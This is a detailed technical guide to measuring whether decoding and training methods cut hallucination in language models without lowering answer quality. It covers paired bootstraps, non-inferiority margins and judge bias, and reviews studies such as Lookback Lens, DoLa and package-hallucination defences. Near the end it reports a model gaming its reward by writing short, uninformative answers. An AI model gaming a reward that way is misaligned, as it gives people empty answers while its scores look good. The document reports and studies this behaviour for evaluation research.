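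| Total | 10 / 50 (20.0%) | 6 / 47 (12.8%) |

The measured drop is 7.2 points. The bootstrap works as follows:

1. A program draws five conversations at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some can appear twice and others not at all.
2. It calculates both methods' hallucination rates on the conversations it drew and subtracts one from the other.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times and sorts the differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

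If the program draws A, C, C, D and E, the rates are 27.1% and 16.3%, a drop of 10.8 points. If it draws A, B, B, D and E, they are 13.5% and 9.8%, a drop of 3.7 points. The same procedure works for quality scores, with the average score in place of the rate.

The program must draw whole conversations, with all their turns and both methods' answers. If it drew single turns or claims, it would treat one repeated error as several independent ones. A common approximation shows how much information is lost:

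effective number of claims = number of claims / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of claims per conversation and r is the correlation between claims in the same conversation. The team's 600 conversations give 9,000 claims per method, or 15 per conversation. If r is 0.2, the 9,000 claims contain as much information as about 2,400 independent claims. For a drop from 20% to 17%, the 95% margin of error before pairing would be about 2.2 points, but treating the claims as independent would give 1.1.

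The size of this effect varies. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard errors on a test with many questions about each passage, but raised them by only 10% on another reading test. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) examined statistical links between measurements of single turns in 202 chatbot conversations. Of 65 links that looked significant when every turn counted separately, 30 failed a stricter test that included resampling whole conversations. Most of the turns came from one user, so that share may not be typical. On a set of counselling dialogues, resampling whole recordings typically made the intervals 1.7 times as wide, while on three other public collections a similar correction changed few conclusions or none. Pairing should also weaken the effect, because it removes difficulty that both methods share. Resampling whole conversations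 is still the safer choice, since it makes little difference when the turns are independent.

Published tests already work this way. For example, *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) resamples whole conversations 10,000 times and compares all conditions on the same conversations each time. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) calculates paired tests and clustered standard errors from a table of results, so testers don't have to write that code.

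### Why "no significant loss" is not enough

A significance test assumes that two methods are equally good and rejects that assumption only if the data make it implausible. A small test can rarely reject it. If the paired differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval from a test with 20 conversations extends about 0.7 points on either side of the measured difference. A measured loss of 0.6 points would not be significant, even though it is twice the team's margin.

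Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the only basis for claiming equivalence was a test that had failed to find a significant difference.

A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, write the two hypotheses for comparing models in this form:

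to reject: new score − baseline score ≤ −margin

to establish: new score − baseline score > −margin

The test assumes that the new method is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. Quality counts as kept if the whole interval for the difference in quality lies above −0.3. The invented results below show how this differs from looking for a significant loss.

| Measured difference | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Quality kept, with a margin of 0.3? |
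|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.20 to +0.10 | No | Yes |
| −0.05 | −0.45 to +0.35 | No | Not shown |
| −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.60 | −0.80 to −0.40 | Yes | No |

The third result means that the loss is real but smaller than the margin. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had significantly different accuracy in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10.

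The tester also has to choose the interval's confidence level in advance. A European Medicines Agency guideline for drug trials uses a 95% interval, while *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* cites a recommendation to use a 90% interval, which is narrower and so makes the test easier to pass.

A bad method can pass a careless test. Axelsson warns that poorly delivered treatments tend to look alike, which favours a finding of non-inferiority. In a decoding test, two methods will also look alike if a bug leaves the new one switched off, or if the judge gives nearly every answer a 9. The team can guard against this by checking how many answers changed and by including some deliberately damaged answers, such as ones with the second half missing. If the quality judge doesn't score these clearly lower, its finding that two methods are equal is weak evidence.

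Small losses can also add up. If a team adopts three changes in a row and each lowers the score by 0.2 points, each could pass a comparison with the previous version, but the assistant would end up 0.6 points worse. The team should therefore also compare each new method with the original baseline.

### Why 80 conversations are too few

For the average of n paired differences, the interval extends either way by:

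1.96 × standard deviation / √n

With a standard deviation of 1.5 and MT-Bench's 80 conversations, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 1.5 / √80, or about 0.33 points, either way. Even if the two methods get the same average score, the interval runs from −0.33 to +0.33 and can't rule out a loss of 0.3. A 90% interval would extend only 0.28 points either way, so the same result would pass. Anyone who chose the confidence level after seeing the scores could therefore decide whether the method passes.

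The standard deviation is invented but realistic. The variances Zhu and colleagues report for five models on MT-Bench imply standard deviations from about 1.1 to 1.9 for two independent sets of answers from the same model.

Bringing the interval just inside 0.3 takes 97 conversations, but the method then passes only if its measured score is at least about as high as the baseline's. If the two methods are truly equal, chance will put the new one slightly behind about half the time, and it will fail. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of conversations needed for an 80% chance of passing:

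n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² / (margin − true loss)²

| Margin | True loss | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | about 197 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | about 442 |
| 0.2 | 0 | about 442 |
| 0.15 | 0 | about 785 |

The team could write more two-turn questions in MT-Bench's eight categories, or collect several answers to each existing question. More answers average out the randomness in sampling and judging, but not real differences in the method's effect from question to question. If these two sources contribute equally to the variance, averaging four answers per question under each method would narrow the interval from ±0.33 to about ±0.26 points. With greedy decoding, repeats average out only the judge's randomness. New questions are therefore the better choice, and they also make the result less dependent on 80 prompts from 2023.

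### When judge offsets cancel

MT-Bench scores depend heavily on the judge. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and then GPT-4 Turbo score the same answers, and the average fell from 3.36 to 2.48. Newer judges also disagree. In Zhu and colleagues' study, five models each answered the MT-Bench questions and judged all the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.39 with Llama 3.3 70B as judge and 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

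A judge's offset is the difference between the average score it gives and the average for the whole panel. With one judge and one answer per question, offsets accounted for more than 94% of the variance in each model's score, and random variation in questions, answers and verdicts accounted for the rest. Adding questions reduces the random variation but does not change the offsets.

In a paired comparison, an offset cancels if the same judge scores both methods and is equally strict or lenient with both. This invented example shows one case where the offset cancels and two where it doesn't.

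| Judge | Baseline | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| Takes 2 points off every answer | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Scores every answer a quarter lower | 5.25 | 5.1 | −0.15 |
| Adds half a point for the new method's shorter answers | 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.3 |

In Muennighoff and colleagues' figures, changing the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo lowered scores by 1.03 points (25%) in the first turn and 0.76 points (29%) in the second. The drop seems closer to a fixed percentage than to a fixed number of points. If differences between scores shrank in the same proportion, a margin of 0.3 points under GPT-4 would correspond to about 0.22 under GPT-4 Turbo. A team that changes its quality judge should therefore set the margin again.

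A judge that favours one method's style is a more serious problem. When Claude was the judge, GPT-5.2 beat Qwen by 2.5 points, but when Qwen was the judge, it scored itself 0.11 points higher than GPT-5.2. Judges are less likely to disagree this much about two decoding methods for one model, because the answers are more similar than those from two different models. But a judge can still prefer one method's answers because of their length or added hedges. In Sun's study, changing the judge moved the score for greedy decoding by up to 24 points. The gap between greedy decoding and one method hardly changed, but the result of the comparison with another method reversed.

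The best check is to have a judge model from a different company re-score the saved answers. If the two judges rank the methods differently, the team should report both results and have people read a sample of the answers where the verdicts differ.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating several judges through the questions, which costs no more than using one judge for the same number of verdicts. With five verdicts per question, a single judge chose a different winner from the full panel in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%. For a paired comparison, the same judge must score both answers to a question. The tester should shuffle the questions so that no judge gets mostly one category. Rotation can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for detailed answers.

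### Sun's reporting checklist

Sun recommends that researchers who test methods for making models more truthful do seven things:

1. Report any overlap between the method's training data and the test questions, with the dataset versions and question identifiers.
2. Use judges from more than one model family. For each judge, give the effect on every label separately (such as "truthful" and "informative"), the agreement with other judges, and the exact model and run.
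3. Try at least two versions of the judge's instructions on the same answers, and keep the instructions and answer identifiers.
4. Compare the method with a range of temperature and top-p settings under the same conditions, with the same questions and the same length limit for each pass.
5. Analyse separately the effects of length, refusals and remarks such as "Here is the revised answer", and state the exact rules for selecting answers and how many each rule selected.
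6. Give intervals for the paired differences from at least 1,000 bootstrap draws, along with the random seeds and the planned tests.
7. Repeat the evaluation, with at least three seeds where chance plays a part, and report what varied and how the program handled failures.

Sun's data support the third and seventh points, which may seem excessive. The same 100 answers scored from 76% to 83% across three versions of the judge's instructions. In another check, two judges each scored the same 17 answers twice at temperature 0, and each gave one answer a different score the second time. The checklist omits a quality margin and a smallest useful drop in hallucination, so testers should add both.

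### Acting on the result

In the table, "not shown" covers both a clear failure and an interval too wide to settle whether the method passes. In the second case, the team should plan a larger test with new conversations. Adding a few conversations at a time until the method passes would make it more likely to pass by chance.

| Hallucination | Quality | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Kept | Adopt the method if it also meets the minimum for supported claims, a second judge agrees, and the extra computation is affordable. |
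| Down | Not shown to be kept | If the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses, run a larger test. If the loss clearly exceeds the margin, try a weaker setting on the tuning questions, or use the method only where false claims do more harm than less helpful answers. |
| Not shown to be down | Kept | Keep the baseline. Run a larger test only if the interval still includes a useful drop. |
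| Not shown to be down | Not shown to be kept | Check for bugs and read some answers. If both intervals are wide, the test was too small to say anything. Otherwise, drop the method. |

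## What controlled comparisons have found

Very few researchers have scored the same conversation test separately for general quality and hallucination. The clearest example is *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which used MT-Bench. The larger comparisons of decoding methods mostly use single questions, so they can't show whether a method stops an error in one answer from causing more errors in the next.

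### A conversation test scored twice

Lookback Lens tries to keep an answer faithful to the text the model has been given. It uses the model's attention to earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 separate attention heads, and a program calculates this ratio for each, using the average attention per token:

lookback ratio = attention to the supplied text / (attention to the supplied text + attention to the model's own answer)

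The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,000 news summaries that GPT-4o had checked. The classifier uses these ratios to predict whether a stretch of text contains a hallucination. As the model writes an answer, it samples eight versions of the next eight tokens, and the program keeps the version that the classifier rates least likely to contain a hallucination. This repeats until the answer ends.

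On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 answered the first question of each conversation and Llama-2-7B-Chat answered the second, so every method continued the same conversation. GPT-4 scored the second answers with the usual MT-Bench instructions. GPT-4o scored 50 of them for faithfulness to the conversation, leaving out mathematics and apparently also reasoning and coding. Both scales run from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). The other methods in the table use the same sampling procedure with a different classifier.

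| Method | Faithfulness | General quality |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Lookback Lens | 6.27 | 5.10 |
| Text classifier trained on 731,000 examples | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Text classifier trained on the researchers' own data | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Classifier reading layer 24 of the model | 5.65 | 5.16 |
| Classifier reading layer 28 | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| Classifier reading layer 32 | 5.49 | 4.91 |

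Chuang and colleagues' test is too small to establish their conclusion that Lookback Lens reduces hallucination without lowering quality, although the scores are in that direction. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the previous section's example, the 95% margin of error is about 0.42 points for 50 answers and 0.33 for 80. The 0.19-point gain in faithfulness would be smaller than either margin, and quality could have fallen by 0.3 points despite the identical quality scores. Each score also comes from a single run.

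The table shows why two scores are necessary. The layer 24 classifier has the highest quality score but one of the lowest faithfulness scores, so anyone who judged by quality alone would have chosen a method that seems to hallucinate more than greedy decoding.

The faithfulness instructions also have a weakness. Under them, the judge counts misinformation "not found or not supported by the chat history". A judge could apply this to a true fact that the second question asks the model to add, so the score measures faithfulness rather than factual accuracy.

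The evidence from news summaries is stronger. Lookback Lens raised the share of summaries without unsupported statements from 49.0% to 58.6% on 1,000 articles. With the same sampling procedure, the three classifiers based on the model's layers scored 47.5% to 48.9%, so choosing among eight versions doesn't by itself explain the gain. People checked 70 of GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries and agreed with 68. The method's main limitation is that it can't correct an error that appears in all eight versions.

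### Factual accuracy and user preference in a chat model

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 decoding methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It measured factual accuracy with FActScore and, on a separate set of questions, measured general quality by how often a judge preferred Llama's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Decoding | Supported claims | Preferred to the older model |
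|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.7% | 76.4% |
| Beam search | 47.8% | 77.9% |
| Temperature sampling | 45.1% | 77.8% |
| Top-p | 44.8% | 78.0% |
| Contrastive decoding with a smaller model | 46.1% | 81.2% |
| DoLa | 36.4% | 55.4% |

Contrastive decoding did slightly better than greedy decoding on accuracy and clearly better on preference. But the researchers used each method's best settings for each dataset, and greedy decoding has no settings to choose. Choosing the best settings could account for part of contrastive decoding's small gains in accuracy.

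DoLa did much worse than every other method. Shi and colleagues read its answers and found that it often failed to stop properly. This is a reason for caution about using DoLa with a chat model, but it is weak evidence on whether contrasting layers helps a model choose the right fact, because an answer that runs on can add false claims and annoy readers.

They also found that the decoding method mattered less after instruction tuning. On one set of programming problems, scores across methods ranged from 7.8% to 21.2% for the original Llama 2 model and from 16.0% to 21.6% for the chat version. One reason is that the chat model was more certain of its next token, so contrastive decoding was less likely to change which token was chosen. When continuing news articles, the chat model had an average entropy of 0.52, compared with 2.37 for the original model.

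### Sun's comparison of 15 methods

The broadest test on instruction-tuned models is Sun's *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. It covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three question sets (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval), though not every method was run on every model or set. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, and the main score is the share of answers that were both.

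These are the main results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The changes come from unrounded scores.

| Method | Questions | Greedy decoding | Method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% | +1.0 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 100 | 59.0% | 61.0% | +2.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0% | 57.0% | −2.0 |
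| Inference-time intervention, best of four settings | 100 | 58.0% | 56.0% | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1% | 59.1% | −2.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 200 | 61.0% | 73.0% | +12.0 |

Inference-time intervention changes the model's internal activity while it generates text. TRACE-LD is a small trained add-on that adjusts the token scores. The last two methods prompt the model to revise its answer or to reason before answering, without changing decoding.

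No method that changes token choices clearly beat greedy decoding. The 95% interval for the gain at a temperature of 0.3 is −1.5 to +3.5 points, so even that gain could be chance. All seven DoLa settings scored one to three points below greedy decoding. These seven results aren't independent, because they share 200 questions and one baseline, and a one-point loss is only two questions. Still, they make it unlikely that DoLa would improve this model by as much as the 12 to 17 points originally reported for LLaMA models. Sun reimplemented DoLa because the official program doesn't support Llama 3, so a difference in the code could also have affected the result.

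The test of PruneCD described earlier found the opposite on a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, where DoLa gained about 15 points on the same measure. The difference is probably due to the baselines. With greedy decoding, only 42.0% of answers in that test were informative, compared with 69.0% in Sun's first 100 questions, so DoLa had more room to improve the score by making the model answer more often. The two results are compatible if DoLa mostly changes how often a model gives a real answer.

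Sun concludes that contrastive decoding also makes the model more cautious without making it more accurate. As the contrast strength rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. The share of truthful answers varied between 84% and 93% with no trend, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Most settings were tested on only 50 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 13 points, but the 34-point fall in informative answers is much larger.

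Sun used 100 questions at a strength of 0.5, and we can work out from the published percentages what happened to each kind of answer.

| Answers per 100 questions | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 59 | 57 |
| True but uninformative | 7 | 36 |
| False but informative | 10 | 4 |
| False and uninformative | 24 | 3 |

The number of false answers fell by 27, from 34 to 7, while the number of useful true answers fell by only two. However, uninformative answers, which give the judge little content to check, accounted for 21 of the 27. The number of false informative answers fell by six. An operator who strongly prefers no answer to a false one might still want this method, but would first need people to read the answers the judge marked as false.

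Changes to decoding can be poorly targeted. TRACE-LD altered the model's choice at 15.3% of token positions, and about half of these changes involved words such as "the" and "of". The changes were spread evenly through the answers rather than clustered around facts. On 500 HaluEval questions, TRACE-LD lowered the score by 5.8 points (interval −9.2 to −2.4).

An earlier version of TRACE-LD had seemed to work, gaining 7.5 points, but 27.2% of the test questions were also in its training data. The two versions also generated their answers under different conditions, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference between their results.

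### Asking the model to reason or revise

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers, gained 12 points, the most of any ordinary method in the table. Longer answers alone don't explain the gain, because a concise version scored 75% with answers averaging 245 characters, compared with 554 for greedy decoding. The concise version also took roughly half as much computation as greedy decoding.

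Having a model revise its first answer can also help, but the improvement may not come from explicit criticism. On the same 200 questions, the model scored 73.5% both when it critiqued its answer before revising it and when it was simply asked to rewrite it. When asked only to verify its answer, it scored 8%, because it tended to reply with yes or no.

A prompt that told the model to act as a fact-checker scored 80.2% on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 19.1 points above greedy decoding. Sun excludes this result from the main comparison because the prompt also told the model to consider common beliefs, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The prompt might help much less on questions about obscure dates.

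Chain-of-thought prompting helps some models more than others. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% with it and 76.1% with greedy decoding, though Sun's records don't show how many questions each figure covers. On TriviaQA, the gain was about 16 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.6 for Llama-3-8B and 2 for Llama-3.3-70B. With greedy decoding, those models already answered 62.8%, 75.6% and 90% of the questions correctly, so the gain was smaller where there were fewer errors to correct. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the strongest current models may gain little on questions this easy.

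### How the judge changes the winner

The chain-of-thought gain on TruthfulQA also depends on a single judge, because Sun couldn't recover the answers for other judges to score. Sun still had the self-critique answers and gave them to two more judges with the same instructions. The last two columns show the change for revisions that were longer or shorter than the first answer.

| Judge | Greedy decoding | Self-critique | Change in points | 95% interval | 408 longer revisions | 382 shorter revisions |
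|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

A tester would adopt self-critique based on Llama's scores but reject it based on Astra's. The scores differ mostly on whether the longer revisions were truthful. Overall, Llama's truthfulness scores rose by 3.5 points, while Astra's fell by 3.4.

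Sun suggests that a strict judge may find more to reject in a longer answer, because under the instructions any false claim counts against the whole answer. Astra is the newest and most capable of the three judges, so it may be catching errors that the others miss, but it may also be rejecting true statements. Sun had no human labels to show which judge is right. Some of the revisions' extra length also comes from the unequal token limits described in the previous section.

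The judges agreed much more closely on TRACE-LD. Its score differed from greedy decoding's by −2.0 points with Llama's original marks, +1.0 when Llama judged the same answers again, −1.5 with Qwen and −2.3 with Astra. All four intervals include zero. Greedy decoding's score ranged from 39.4% to 63.2% across these four sets of marks, so a large difference in strictness doesn't always change the comparison. Differences in strictness seem to matter more when one method changes the length or form of the answers.

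The wording of the scoring instructions also affects scores. Llama scored the same 100 greedy answers at 83% with a detailed scoring guide, 80% with a yes-or-no question and 76% with strict criteria. Most of the difference came from truthfulness, which ranged from 79% to 89%, while informativeness stayed between 84% and 87%. The seven-point difference in overall scores is larger than the effect of any method in Sun's table except chain-of-thought prompting. Someone who compared a new method's score with a published baseline that used different wording could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an improvement.

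### Checking invented software packages

Some hallucinations are easy to check without a language model as judge. For example, when a model recommends a software package, a program can look up the name in the official list. An invented name is also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under that name for users to install.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested such defenses on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recommended packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages, and the researchers repeated every test three times. They kept each method at one setting throughout so that they could not tune it to the test.

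The first column below shows the average hallucination rate across the 32 combinations of model and language. The other two show approximate totals for Python, calculated from the published rates and counts.

| Method | Average share of names invented | Invented names, Python | Real names, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 29.7% | 19,800 | 60,200 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 9,200 | 38,600 |
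| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 6,500 | 18,000 |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 3,800 | 13,900 |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 16,600 | 34,900 |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | 33.8% | 13,600 | 35,700 |
| Retrieval from the package list | 18.1% | 6,900 | 53,000 |

Nudging has a second model choose the next token when the first is unsure. It produced the fewest invented Python packages, but mostly by recommending far fewer packages, real or not. Retrieval, which adds information from the package list to the prompt, did much better because it kept most of the real packages. On JavaScript, however, retrieval raised the hallucination rate for seven of the eight models.

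A model can list real packages that have nothing to do with the task, so Djire and colleagues also measured how well the recommendations matched a set of suitable packages. They found that greedy decoding gave the best average balance between avoiding invented names and staying useful. Their figures may contain an error, because two models have exactly the same rates of invented names for greedy decoding and sampling in all four languages. Without those two models, greedy decoding still does better, with an average rate of 25.3% compared with 30.7% for sampling.

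DoLa's poor average comes almost entirely from the two DeepSeek models, which invented between 54% and 91% of the names when using it. Without those two models, DoLa's average is 23.1%, close to greedy decoding's 21.7%. An operator would need to test DoLa on the exact model it will run on, because a method that does little harm to one model can do serious harm to another.

Active layer-contrastive decoding is a version of DoLa that applies the contrast only at selected tokens. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) presents it as an improvement, comparing it with greedy decoding and DoLa on nine models, most of them instruction-tuned. The newer test by Djire and colleagues doesn't refute that claim, because the original method learns when to apply the contrast, while they used a simpler rule and applied it whenever the model's entropy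 was at least 1.

They also tested for another kind of quality loss by having the models write complete programs. With greedy decoding, six of the eight models wrote code with almost no syntax errors. The methods that altered token choices introduced more errors, especially in Rust and JavaScript. With nudging, 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs had a syntax error. A single changed token can break a program, so a method that does no obvious harm to an essay may still be unsuitable for code.

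### Contrastive decoding with images

Models that read images sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Contrastive decoding is meant to prevent this by also running the model on a worse version of the input and subtracting that prediction from the original one. Visual contrastive decoding makes the worse version by adding noise to the picture, while self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the picture that seem least useful.

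*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the subtraction itself reduces hallucinations. Contrastive methods usually sample tokens and apply the plausibility constraint, which removes improbable ones. The constraint could reduce errors by itself. If improbable words have a combined probability of 2% at each position, a caption with 20 such positions has a 33% chance of containing at least one. Removing those words makes sampling more like greedy decoding, with or without the subtraction.

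The researchers tested this by running the constraint alone. The table gives the share of 500 captions that named at least one object not in the picture.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
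| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models, and the constraint alone beat both contrastive methods on two of them. On the third, LLaVA, self-introspective decoding beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points, a difference that chance could easily explain with 500 captions.

The researchers then replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size and kept the constraint. On LLaVA, the result was 51.4% instead of 57.2% for visual contrastive decoding, and 51.5% instead of 51.8% for self-introspective decoding. Random numbers carry no information about the picture, so the contrast didn't seem to add any useful information. The researchers also examined individual words and found that all the contrasts raised the scores of invented objects more often than they lowered them.

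Greedy decoding reduced errors without lowering general quality. On a separate set of 60 image questions, it scored 62.1 for quality with LLaVA, compared with 56.1 for sampling, and it also scored highest with the other two models. However, a single language model judged these answers.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) warn in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that gains on yes-or-no questions can also be misleading, because a method can improve its score just by making a model say "yes" or "no" more often. Bendre and colleagues found that adding the same number to the score of "yes" on every question raised LLaVA's accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, above all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the best number on the same questions, so the gain is probably a little too high. But adding a fixed number doesn't help a model detect what is in the picture, so even a real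 gain of this size is weak evidence of better perception.

The warning about sampling applies to text too. Kulkarni and colleagues found that greedy decoding also produced fewer hallucinations than sampling when models had to follow a supplied text. Any text method that includes the constraint could therefore look good against sampling at a temperature of 1, even if its contrast had no effect. Comparing the method with greedy decoding and with the constraint alone avoids this problem.

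The finding that random numbers work as well as the contrast may not carry over easily to text. A blurred or noisy picture still gives the model a lot of information about which objects are present. Both predictions contain that information, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it. When the contrast removes a written passage completely, the weaker prediction can't contain facts that only the passage supplies. The experiment with random numbers would need to be repeated on text to see whether the contrast adds anything there.

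### Effects on creativity

A method could also reduce hallucination by making a model less inventive, which would matter for writing stories or coming up with new ideas. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested DoLa alongside two methods that don't change decoding: retrieval and Chain of Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, generates questions to check it, and revises it.

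The researchers used 199 programming problems and 50 story prompts, adding more and more constraints to each. For programs, they measured originality by the share of techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely word sequences recurred, and they didn't test retrieval. The percentages are changes relative to each model's ordinary score.

| Method | Originality of programs | Variety in stories |
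|---|---|---|
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | About 2% to 8% lower |
| Chain of Verification | Mostly 2% to 4% higher, and up to 12.5% for the smallest model | About 2% to 8% higher |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | – |

DoLa's effect was small but mostly in the same direction. The methods barely changed whether programs were correct and met the constraints, or how coherent stories were and how well they followed instructions. This is weak evidence that DoLa does not lower general quality.

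The measures of originality are rough. A program that doesn't work still gets credit for using an unusual technique, and longer stories tend to repeat more word sequences just because they are longer. The researchers also didn't measure hallucination in these tests, so we can't tell how much accuracy, if any, DoLa gained when it lost variety.

Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa suppresses creativity by subtracting the early layers' predictions. They found that activity in early layers was the best predictor of originality, and that boosting the layers most closely linked to originality made answers more original. But they sampled at a temperature of 1, and DoLa normally includes the plausibility constraint, which removes unusual words before the subtraction has any effect. The constraint could therefore account for part of the lost variety. Testing it alone would show how much.

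### Why some earlier results were better

DoLa's gains on the original LLaMA models were large, and the newer results don't disprove them. Base models have more problems that decoding can fix. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the base Llama 2 model repeated itself when it continued news articles with greedy decoding. DoLa raised the model's score from 40 to 94, on a scale where 100 means the text closely resembles human writing. The chat version repeated itself much less, and its score rose only from 58 to 64.

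Less repetitive answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Even on the original Llama 2 model, DoLa lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 62.9% to 62.0% and made translations worse in all four directions tested. A tester who sees a gain on a base model should therefore find out whether the answers became more accurate or less repetitive, or whether the model became more willing to answer. Instruction tuning may already have produced the last two changes, leaving the decoding method little to add.

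The positive results with supplied passages are harder to attribute to weak models or sampling. As described earlier, factorized contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding by 6.5 points on two instruction-tuned models. Lookback Lens also beat greedy decoding on news summaries. In both cases, the supplied text contained the right information, and the method only had to make the model follow it more closely.

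A contrast between two layers has no such text to draw on. The model's later layers may be better at choosing words for many reasons, and only some of these concern facts. This difference could explain why contrasts work better with a passage than without one, but none of these studies tested that directly. A good test would give one model the same questions with and without a passage and compare each contrast with greedy decoding. It would need long answers to measure quality as well, because the gains from factorized contrastive decoding come almost entirely from answers of a few words.

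## Training methods as an alternative to decoding

Training changes the probabilities that decoding works with. It can also use a judgment of a whole answer, so a model can learn to leave out the kinds of claims it often gets wrong and write the rest as before. This is a reason to expect training to improve accuracy with less loss of quality than decoding does, and an early comparison supports this. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) trained models to prefer the more accurate of two answers, which improved Llama-2-Chat's accuracy more than DoLa did. But some of the resulting biographies gave accurate facts in an unnatural order, a loss of quality that can't be measured by counting facts.

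### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question.
2. For each answer, a program picks the eight most relevant passages from web pages it saved for that question in advance.
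3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with the passages. The answer earns 1 if nothing in the passages contradicts it and 0 otherwise.
4. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its original probabilities.

If two of the eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes those two more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight fail, their rewards all equal the average, and the reward provides no training signal for that question.

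The reward has two gaps. A claim still passes if the passages don't mention it, so an invented but obscure detail can earn the full reward. Also, "I don't know" always earns 1, while an answer with probability p of being right earns only p on average. The reward alone would therefore favour declining every question, and only the penalty keeps the model answering. In one test with a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

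The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and had it write biographies. In the table, "incorrect" includes claims that the evidence didn't support, and the last row is a calculation of what would happen if the model dropped claims at random.

| Average biography | Claims | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| After training | 13.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Random cut to 13.6 claims | 13.6 | 4.0 | 9.6 |

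The trained model kept more than twice as many correct claims as cutting claims at random would have left. It must therefore be selecting the claims it is more likely to get right, not just writing less.

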